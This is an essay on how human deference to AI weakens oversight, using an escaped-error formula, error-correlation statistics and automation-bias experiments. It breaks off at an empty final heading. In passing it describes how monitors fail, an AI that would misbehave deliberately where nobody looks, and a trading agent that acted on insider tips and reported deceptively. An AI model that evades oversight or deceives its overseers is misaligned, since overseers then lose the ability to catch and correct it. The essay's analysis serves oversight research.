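# Human deference to AI and the independent checking that oversight needs

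## The argument that deference weakens oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means finding and correcting an AI system's errors or misconduct. People rate the system's answers during training, review what it produces, and audit the results later. Regulators rely heavily on oversight. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human overseers for systems the Act classes as high-risk. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) describe oversight as deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when there seems to be a risk, and they judge it by how much it reduces harm.

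An overseer who agrees with everything the AI produces provides no independent check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI weakens the attention and skill that oversight requires, until people approve plans they have not really examined. If so, a person's approval of an AI output may be weak evidence that the output is correct.

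### Where human judgement enters

Ratings come first, during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant way of shaping a language model after its initial training on text. People compare outputs, and the model learns to produce more of what they prefer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the process into four steps. First, annotators rank several outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, the developer combines the rankings where more than one person rated the same output. Third, a second model, called the reward model, learns from the combined rankings to score any possible output. Fourth, the developer adjusts the language model so that its outputs score higher. An annotator's mistake can spread because the reward model generalises from it to outputs that nobody rated.

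Coyne points out that developers may want annotators to extend the developers' own judgement, to cast a representative vote, or to give independent evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is true. Deference most clearly damages ratings used as evidence. An annotator who asks a chatbot which answer is better and submits its reply has given the developer an AI's opinion labelled as a human's. Paid online workers do similar things. In surveys with 250 respondents, *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that the share of AI-assisted responses ranged from under 10% on the recruitment platform Prolific to over 80% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The respondents were not annotators working for an AI developer, so we can only guess how much training data has the same problem.

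Some training needs no human rater. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes two substitutes. With AI feedback, a language model picks the better output, and any bias or overconfidence in that model can distort the training. With verifiable rewards, the developer scores outputs using an external check, such as whether a program passes its tests. A failed test is evidence of a wrong answer regardless of what anyone believes, so correction can come from sources other than human judgement, though someone still has to choose the tests.

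Review before use is the form of oversight that most users encounter, and in software it is under visible strain. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human reviewers long before experts become unable to understand it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in which 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in software delivery, and 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. A vendor of AI code review sponsored the survey, which is a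 reason to treat the figures with caution.

Audits happen after the fact. A senior radiologist might re-read a sample of last month's scans, or an outside examiner might investigate how a faulty model reached customers. Bodkin and colleagues propose auditing people as well as products. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI-assisted research and ask the humans responsible to explain it without AI help, and work would stop if they could not. Audits depend on records, which are often incomplete. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that automate parts of scientific research. They found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces that an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

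### Deference, trust, delegation and obedience

Deference means adopting an AI's answer because the AI gave it, without testing it against other evidence. Checking means trying to find out whether the output is right using evidence beyond the output, so reading an answer and finding it plausible does not count. Examples of checks include running the code, opening the cited source, and working the problem again.

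Justified trust can look like deference from outside, but it rests on evidence about the AI's record. A radiologist who has compared a scan-reading tool with confirmed diagnoses for a year has good reason to accept its next reading. But agreement based on that record adds no evidence about the new scan. The evidence came from earlier cases, and it becomes outdated when the developer updates the tool.

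Someone who delegates a task to an AI may or may not check the result. In the mathematical model in *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker chooses how often to hand a task to the AI and, separately, how much effort to spend verifying its output.

Obedience is compliance with a rule or a superior. A nurse whose hospital requires staff to follow a software recommendation may obey while believing the recommendation is wrong, and the hospital could still ask for the nurse's judgement and use it. If the nurse defers to the software instead, the hospital can't do this, because the nurse has formed no separate judgement.

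Behaviour alone rarely shows which of these is at work. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of how people oversee AI agents, adjusted their scrutiny to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. Much of their reduced oversight was deliberate, but some participants realised only later that they had stopped paying attention. Usage data are just as ambiguous. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asks the user to approve each action. New users switched off these approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step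 to watching and stepping in. That may well be right, but an interruption is not always a check. In 17% of sampled interruptions, the user complained that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

### The escaped error rate

Three quantities are enough to state the argument. The AI error rate, p, is the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The check rate, v, is the share of outputs that someone checks. The catch rate, q, is the probability that checking a wrong output reveals the error.

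Suppose reviewers choose which outputs to check at random, so that wrong outputs are no likelier than right ones to get a check. A given output is then wrong and checked with probability pv, and wrong, checked and caught with probability pvq. The wrong outputs that remain are escaped errors, which people accept and act on:

escaped error rate = p − pvq = p(1 − vq)

Take 10,000 outputs with an error rate of 2%, so that 200 are wrong, and a catch rate of 0.6.

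| Check rate (v) | Outputs checked | Wrong outputs among them | Errors caught | Errors escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 100 | 60 | 140 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 20 | 12 | 188 |

Even universal checking lets 80 errors through, because checkers miss things. As the check rate drops from 100% to 10%, the number of caught errors falls from 120 to 12, while the number that escape more than doubles. A manager who counts reported errors would seem to see a tenfold improvement. To learn that the AI had not improved, the manager would have to divide the caught errors by the number of outputs checked, which gives 1.2% in every row.

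Deference can lower both v and q in this formula. A reviewer who approves an output without testing it has not checked it, so the true v is lower than it appears from the approval log. A reviewer who does test, but leans on the AI's own explanation, may have a lower q. The formula also slightly overstates the benefit of oversight, since it assumes that every caught error gets fixed. Huang and colleagues allow for failed repairs. If a worker's second attempt succeeds only 75% of the time, the value in their illustrative example, full checking leaves 110 wrong outputs here instead of 80. The assumption that outputs are checked at random has the opposite effect and understates the benefit, because a reviewer who can tell which outputs are risky will catch more errors with the same number of checks.

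### The argument in five premises

The case that deference undermines oversight runs as follows.

1. Oversight needs judgements that can differ from the AI's when the AI is wrong.
2. People defer more as AI improves.
3. Judgements that defer carry no such information.
4. Nothing automatically rewards the people who keep checking.
5. Below some level of checking, errors go unnoticed or grow.

If all five hold, better AI will tend to reduce the human information that keeps it in check, unless somebody acts to preserve it.

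Premise 1 is close to true by definition. An independent signal is a judgement that stays informative about the truth when the AI is wrong, so a process with no such signal has a catch rate of zero. A judge can provide this signal even if it is less accurate than the AI overall. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) gave 3,957 safety-related questions to committees of three people and to AI models. The committees scored 62.5% and one model, Sonnet, scored 65.3%, but the committees were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of all the questions. A judge's value as a check depends on error correlation, the degree to which the judge and the AI are wrong on the same cases.

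The same experiment bears on premise 3. When the raters chose among candidate answers supplied by the model, committee accuracy fell only slightly, to 61.7%, but on the questions that the model got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Shi and colleagues caution that they compared conditions and did not isolate a cause. Taken at face value, the result supports the claim that seeing the AI's answers removed almost half of the raters' useful disagreement, which is weaker than what premise 3 claims. Complete deference would remove all of it, but real reviewers mostly defer only in part.

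Premise 2 is a claim about behaviour, and the Claude Code figures fit it only loosely because they show approvals falling as users gained experience with the tool, rather than as the tool improved. More relevantly, Anthropic found that between August and December 2025 the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks of the company's staff doubled, while human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Deference could explain the drop in interventions, but so could the agent making fewer mistakes.

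The dispute over premise 4 is about incentives. Checking takes time. *Waypoint* (2026), a paper on planning with coding agents, cites a study in which verification took 22.4% of session time. In the model of Huang and colleagues, workers with no psychological bias may still delegate too much and verify too little, because they do the work of verifying while their employer bears much of the loss from errors. A better AI can make this worse for some workers. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) extends the argument to whole populations, where individually sensible delegation can add up to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. Economists have studied a similar problem in financial markets. Researching a company costs money, but the results show up in a share price that anyone can see for free, so accurate prices weaken the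 incentive to do the research that makes them accurate.

There is a reasonable case against premise 4. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that own their AI agents and suffer directly when the agents misbehave. In the model, these firms do not necessarily buy too little verification. If no firm's AI adds to a risk that all firms share, a small coordinated cut in verification would even leave society better off. Shared risk weakens that result, because verification then also makes common losses less likely. Premise 4 therefore looks strongest where an undetected error harms someone other than the person deciding whether to check. Even if nothing increases checking automatically, it can be increased deliberately. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments from the 1990s in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more.

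Premise 5 is the most ambitious, and the escaped-error formula alone does not support it. In the formula, escaped errors rise linearly as v falls, so there is no threshold at which they suddenly get worse. A threshold would have to come from something else, most plausibly a feedback loop in which current checking affects the later error rate. Mitchell and colleagues describe a potential loop of this kind but do not measure it. A tired overseer approves a fluent but faulty plan, the developer's training process counts the approval as a success, and the next version of the system is better at producing plans that tired people approve.

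The evidence that bad ratings can go unnoticed is firmer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's recorded preferences between texts, and the participants missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also deliberately corrupted training labels and had to corrupt between one-sixth and one-third of them to halve the strength of the reward signal, which suggests that training tolerates a fair amount of deference. But the standard accuracy measure barely changed, so a developer watching it would have had no warning. Replacing people with AI checkers may hide the problem further. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if checker and worker fail in the same ways, the share of work that appears verified can hold steady while true reliability falls.

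### The accuracy objection

The strongest objection to this argument is that a more accurate AI may need less checking. If an AI errs on 2% of 10,000 outputs, and people check every output and catch 60% of the errors, 80 errors get through. If the AI errs on only 0.8% of outputs, the same number get through with no checking at all. If accuracy improves faster than checking declines, people can defer more every year, still suffer fewer errors, and spend the time saved on something else.

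Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has yet demonstrated an AI aligned well enough to make oversight unnecessary. They add that user approval is a poor guide to whether one exists, since people tend to prefer fluent and agreeable outputs even when these encourage overreliance. Because p is an average, two systems with the same error rate can also differ enormously in how much harm their worst errors do, and an AI that misbehaves deliberately would have reason to do so where nobody looks. To know that p has fallen to 0.8%, someone also has to compare the AI's outputs with evidence it did not supply. These points leave room for a lower check rate than today's, but even if the objection is correct, it does not justify ending checks altogether.

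## What makes a human check independent of the AI

In the escaped-error formula, a check helps only through the catch rate, q, which depends only on cases where the AI is wrong. Tests of whether a human check is independent should use the same cases.

Overall accuracy can hide whether a reviewer is checking the AI independently, so choosing reviewers by accuracy can favor one who only copies it. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. One reviewer copies the AI's answers and scores 80%. A second reviewer works alone, with a 70% chance of being right on any question, and scores about 70%. The second reviewer would get about 14 of the AI's 20 wrong answers right, and the copier would get none.

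Someone still has to work out which of the second reviewer's objections are right, because the reviewer objected to 24 of the AI's 80 correct answers as well as 14 of its 20 wrong ones. An objection therefore raises the chance that the AI is wrong from 20% to 37%, while agreement lowers it to about 10%. A reviewer who decided by coin toss would be statistically independent of the AI, but would object to half of the right answers and half of the wrong ones, leaving the chance of error at 20%. A useful reviewer has to object more often when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

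### Why a high agreement rate proves little

Spanish police use an algorithm called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, cites the audit in its briefing *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The EDPS says that such a figure may reflect trust in the tool, but that it also raises the question of whether officers were really exercising their own judgement.

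The figure alone cannot settle that question. Imagine a tool that rates 1,000 cases as high or low risk and gets 50 of them wrong, and officers who overrule it 50 times. (These numbers are invented, and say nothing about how accurate VioGén is.)

| Which ratings the officers overrule | Agreement with the tool | Tool errors corrected | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 50 wrong ones | 95% | 50 | 0 |
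| 50 picked at random | 95% | 2 or 3 | about 95 |
| 50 that were right | 95% | 0 | 100 |

An auditor would need to know which ratings were wrong to tell the officers in the first row, who are perfect overseers, from those in the last row, who only do harm. A low agreement rate would be just as hard to interpret, since officers might be overruling the tool carelessly.

### Correlated errors and the value of another vote

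Error correlation, r, is 0 when two judges' errors overlap no more than chance would produce, and 1 when the judges always fail together. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the standard formula for how often both judges are wrong. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, then:

share of cases where both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

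The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation. If two judges have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of cases. If the better judge errs only on cases the other also gets wrong, both are wrong on 5% of cases, ten times as many, with the same individual error rates.

Human and AI errors are somewhat correlated even when people haven't seen the AI's answers, because some questions are hard for everyone. In an experiment by Shi and colleagues that compared three-person committees with AI models, the unassisted committees and Anthropic's model Sonnet were both wrong on 22% of questions. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13%, given their error rates.

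Correlation also limits how much a group gains in accuracy by voting. The Condorcet jury theorem (1785) applies to votes on a question with a right and a wrong answer. If each voter is more likely than not to be right, and they err independently, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty. Nine independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 90% of the time. If the nine always vote alike, the majority is right 70% of the time, the same as a single voter.

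Between these extremes, a formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent judges a group is worth. Suppose n judges have errors of equal variance, s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error is then s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m independent judges it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between the unassisted committees and the models, and 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's model Gemini. Two judges with a correlation of 0.41 count as 2/1.41, or about 1.42, independent judges, and two with a correlation of 0.60 count as 2/1.60, or 1.25. Adding people to an AI therefore contributed 0.42 of an independent judge, while adding a second AI contributed 0.25. However many judges are added at the same correlation r, the total cannot exceed 1/r, which is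 about 2.4 at the lower correlation and 1.7 at the higher one.

The formula is only a rough guide because it treats all judges as interchangeable and ignores how accurate they are. But a direct comparison supports the same conclusion. On the held-out test questions, someone who always picked the right answer when either source had it would score between 78.1% and 79.1% using a model and the human committees, and 74.9% using the two models. The committees also corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets, although they were less accurate overall than either model.

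### What AI assistance did to human corrections

The same experiment provides the most direct evidence on whether AI help removes the independent signal. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters. The questions included whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out a task, and which of two replies a user had preferred. The researchers favoured tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, because a nearly perfect model would have left people little to correct. Each committee answer was the most common answer among three raters.

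Someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet and the unassisted committees would have scored 78.0%, almost 13 points more than Sonnet alone, so combining the two could have improved the score a lot. The researchers tried two ways of helping the raters.

In the first method, called Top-N, Sonnet supplied up to three candidate answers, each with a short rationale, and the rater picked the final answer. The interface shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from defaulting to the model's top answer.

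The second method, iterative subtask delegation, was meant to direct human effort to where Gemini was uncertain. Gemini broke the question into subtasks and answered each one several times. If its answers mostly agreed, the interface filled in the common answer for the rater to accept or edit. Otherwise the rater did the subtask. Gemini then either broke the remaining problems down further or assembled a final response for the rater to review.

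| | Top-N (Sonnet) | Subtask delegation (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Committee accuracy without help | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Committee accuracy with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Without help, on questions the model got wrong | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| With help, on questions the model got wrong | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Change on questions the model got right | +7.3 points | +11.5 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed with Top-N because two large changes nearly cancelled out. Accuracy fell by 16.1 points on the 35% of questions that Sonnet got wrong, which lowered overall accuracy by 5.6 points. It rose by 7.3 points on the other 65%, which raised overall accuracy by 4.8 points. The number of questions on which the committee could have corrected Sonnet fell from about 500 to about 280, but an evaluator who looked only at the totals would have concluded that the assistance was harmless.

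Two findings may explain this. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but the right answer was also on the list, raters who chose from the list found it only 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% on the questions about preferred replies. Subtask delegation also left people less to do than intended. On questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks, so most raters were reviewing its work instead of adding their own.

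In one example, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and then told its manager about the tips. The dataset labels the message "not deceptive", and all three unassisted raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates called it deceptive, as Sonnet did, but they were less confident than the unassisted raters. Shi and colleagues write that these raters deferred despite their doubts.

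Assistance can also do harm without anyone copying a wrong verdict. In one case, Gemini correctly identified a Danish film director from clues about birth years on its own, but the subtask interface never showed raters its answer. Each rater started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and they named three different directors, all wrong.

Shi and colleagues treat these comparisons as observational for several reasons. They recruited for each condition in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. Only 11 people answered the robot questions unassisted. Each method also used a different model, so the effect of the method can't be separated from that of the model. On some tasks, the models scored alone could search the web but the assistants could not, so raters sometimes received advice that differed from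 the answer Sonnet or Gemini gave alone. The table therefore does not measure how much signal deference destroys. Still, the fall appeared with both methods, and it is hard to see why worse raters would have done so much better on the questions the model got right.

An independent signal can also be hard to use. Unassisted committees could have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of questions, but they were wrong and Sonnet right on 15.5%, so siding with the humans in every disagreement would have lowered accuracy. Shi and colleagues tested 260 setups for choosing between the human and the AI answer, mostly by comparing how confident each was. Even when they picked the best-performing rule for each setup after seeing the test results, the combination averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources alone.

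### When the reviewer reads the AI's answer first

Most reviewers see the AI's answer before forming a view, but their check can still be independent if they then collect their own evidence. For example, a programmer who reads an AI's code and then runs it on difficult inputs will see if it crashes, whatever they expected.

A reviewer's verdict is independent of the AI if it would change only with the facts of the case, even if it matches the AI's answer every time. If a different answer from the AI would change the verdict while the facts stayed the same, the reviewer is partly repeating the AI. Few workplaces can test this by swapping the AI's answers on live cases, but they can approximate the test by having reviewers record a judgement before seeing the AI's.

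Reading first is riskier when the reviewer has only the answer and their own impression of it to consult, as with the deception questions. It can also narrow what the reviewer looks for. In the experiment, raters chose between two replies to a user who worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. Gemini set subtasks on which reply validated the user's concern in more detail, and filled in its own choice. All three raters who saw the subtasks chose the same reply as Gemini, while all three unassisted raters and the original user had chosen the other. A rater could have worked through every subtask honestly and still judged the replies by the criterion Gemini had set.

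### When the checker is another AI

A second AI is the obvious substitute when human reviewers are scarce. Nearly half of the organisations in Kerner's survey of software engineers already have AI agents review AI-written code. This check is independent only if the two systems fail on different cases, and the evidence so far is discouraging.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was higher for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed questions about Colombian law picked the same wrong option 87%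 of the time. Such overlap is especially damaging for oversight because two models that give the same wrong answer produce no disagreement to investigate.

Forecasting shows the same pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.77 between three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1.

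Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The average correlation between models was 0.391, which made the panel equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent judges. Its majority vote scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for its best single member and about 94% for a simulated panel with the same individual error patterns but independent votes. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on about 0.02% of such cases. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

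These questions are often ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators did not share. But Kohli found about the same effective number, 1.99, on a test with clearer right answers. Averages over pairs can also understate how often a whole panel fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models and found that, on open-ended mathematics, coding and science questions, all of them failed together between 2.5 and 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations implied. When every model gets a question wrong, no method of choosing among their answers can produce a correct one.

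Using models from different companies may do little to prevent shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 openly available models from five families, which judged whether claims were true. They used a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one kind of classifier, choosing two models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly. The benefit is so small because, according to the formula for joint errors, correlation accounts for only about half of the overlap in these data. The rest comes from the models' own error rates, which a change of family does nothing to reduce.

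Gorbett and colleagues also show how hard it is to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. Their method gives two models a pair of opposite claims, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are as consistent as correct answers would be, so the method can't detect the error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted in their written verdicts were false, but such contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false.

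An AI checker is still better than no checker. In the same study, the second model's classifier disagreed with about 40% of the better one's mistakes, which could make the check worthwhile if it costs almost nothing to run. Most of the models in this research are older or smaller than today's best, and most of the tasks involved choosing from fixed options. Newer models make fewer errors, but the link Kim and colleagues found between accuracy and correlated errors gives little reason to expect the remaining errors to be more independent.

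When a developer uses one model to grade another, the judge's own errors can also distort the grades. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate models, whose right answers they could not recognise. A person who asks a second chatbot whether the first was right faces all of these problems.

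### Checks that are independent without being human

The signal can come from a program instead of a person. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks whether each step of a formally written proof follows from the previous ones by fixed rules. It rejects a false step no matter how persuasive the explanation is or how many models endorse it. Ding and colleagues describe such systems as the purest case of automatic verification, and argue that AI discoveries are trustworthy when a verifier, rather than the model itself, decides what counts. They contrast this with ChemCrow, a chemistry agent whose developers found that the model GPT-4, acting as its own evaluator, could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones.

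In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported that month. According to a November post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check. For those papers, a mathematician can run the checker and learn whether the proof is valid without trusting the model or OpenAI. For the others, somebody has to follow the argument. Even when a proof passes the checker, a reader still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the result stated in the paper's title, because a checker such as Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem if the model mistranslates the problem.

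Software tests work in a similar way but cover less. Running a program shows what it does only on the inputs that somebody thought to try, so errors on other inputs can go unnoticed. Also, if the same AI writes both the program and its tests, and has misunderstood what the customer wanted, the program will pass. The same could happen with two AI agents that share a misunderstanding, so correlated errors between models can make the tests unreliable even when the computer runs them correctly.

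Experiments and real-world outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, but someone has to measure them. Ding and colleagues mention A-Lab, an automated laboratory that reported making dozens of new inorganic compounds. Critics later questioned how it had identified what it had made. Outcomes can also arrive too late to prevent harm, and sometimes the decision under review changes them. If the police protect someone a tool rated at high risk and no attack follows, the rating may have been wrong, or the protection may have worked.

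## How often people accept wrong AI answers

In the escaped-error formula, people accept a share 1 − vq of the AI's wrong outputs. Researchers can measure that share by showing people wrong answers and counting how many they accept. The measured share ranges from about one in ten to four in five, depending on who is deciding, how easy the error is to see, and which cases the researchers count.

### Automation bias, complacency and justified reliance

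Automation bias means following an automated recommendation against the available evidence, or without looking for any, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because of a false warning while the temperature gauge reads normal. Complacency means failing to monitor a system that needs watching, as when a pilot doesn't notice that the autopilot has drifted off course. In 2010 Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military, and traced both problems to how people divide their attention. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), people skip verification most when they have many other things to think about.

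Someone who accepts a wrong answer from a source that is right 98% of the time may still have decided sensibly. To show bias, a researcher needs evidence that the person ignored easily available information, or accepted bad advice almost as readily as good advice.

The first evidence of this kind came from cockpit simulations. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers caught about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, compared with about four-fifths when its reliability varied. Volunteers whose only task was watching the gauges performed well, so the problem seems to arise only when people have a competing task.

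*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students who had an automated aid with students who had only the gauges. When the aid failed to announce an event, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, and students without it responded 97% of the time. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students took the action about 65% of the time, although they knew that the gauges were always right. In *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), professional pilots in a simulator received a false engine-fire warning and shut the engine down even though the other instruments showed no fire.

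In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy less among the most experienced radiologists, but it still fell from 82% to 45%.

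### When researchers choose the AI's errors

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some could also consult Step 3.5 Flash, a language model that got these questions wrong almost every time. Stronger models, such as GPT-5.5, often answered them correctly, so the experiments don't measure how accurate AI is in general.

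In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those with access to it. The live model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with saved wrong answers, and the gap grew to 44% versus 3%.

The other three experiments added money. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining. In the fourth experiment, with 843 people, a reminder of these terms appeared beside every question:

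| | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment for accuracy | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment for accuracy | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Among unpaid participants, access to the AI more than doubled the share of wrong answers. That share rose by 47 percentage points, while the share of declined questions fell by 30 and the share of right answers fell by 17. Some participants must therefore have missed questions that they would have got right alone. Yet in the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it.

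Payment helped a little. With it, participants consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But at the rates offered, participants with AI would still have lost about 36 cents on average over the six questions, against 3 cents for those without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this. The fifth experiment displayed the AI's answer automatically, as search engines now do, and produced much the same results.

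Marcoccia and colleagues argue that accepting such bad advice cannot count as sensible delegation. That is true in hindsight, but the participants had no way of knowing how bad this model was. Somebody who has never seen *Momo*, and whose usual chatbot is right about most films, has little reason to reject a plausible colour, especially when there is no penalty for a wrong answer. An experiment has to include good advice as well to separate bias from a reasonable expectation.

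Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested how often people accept wrong AI answers by using puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult an assistant built on GPT-4o, which at random gave either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when someone adopts the assistant's answer with minimal scrutiny.

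In the first experiment, with 359 people, participants who consulted the AI assistant followed its right answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. Access to the assistant raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, even though about half its answers were wrong.

The 80% figure exaggerates the harm, however. Participants opened the chat on only 53% of the trials where its answer was wrong, so they accepted a wrong answer from it on about 42% of those trials. Many of them would have been wrong anyway, since people working without AI missed 54% of the puzzles. With a faulty assistant available, they missed 69%. The assistant's errors lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, while its right answers raised it by 25. If people used an assistant the same way regardless of its quality, one that was right more than about 36% of the time would have improved their scores overall.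 People can therefore lose much of their independence from an AI while their average accuracy rises.

People followed wrong advice about as often with a 30-second time limit (72% of the time) as without one (75%). In another experiment, Shaw and Nave paid 20 cents per correct answer, added a lottery, and told participants after each puzzle whether they had been right. With these changes, participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, up from 20%. They also followed right advice slightly more often (92% of the time, up from 88%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

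That experiment could not separate the effect of payment from the effect of feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, examined feedback on its own. In their first experiment, 123 psychology students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant, one at a time. The assistant ran on GPT-4.5 and was instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Depending on the student, it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations, and the students learned the correct answer after each one. In the fifth, it argued against the student's answer to a question the student felt unsure about.

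Students changed their answers 95% of the time when the assistant had always been right, and 61% of the time when it had been wrong four times in a row. Some of them would have switched anyway, since the researchers estimated that students this unsure would do so about 40% of the time by chance. But the students knew about the bad record. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant had said incorrect things, they rated the always-wrong one 5.6 and the always-right one 3.0.

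Jones and colleagues report that, across their series of experiments, helpful assistants persuaded people who received feedback 67% of the time, and unhelpful ones persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, people did not learn to prefer the better assistant, and the figures were 38% and 48%. People relied on AI advisors 83% of the time and on human advisors 65% of the time. The AIs were trying to persuade people, which most commercial chatbots are not built to do when they make a mistake. People also found conversations much more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer.

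### Doctors and a model's own errors

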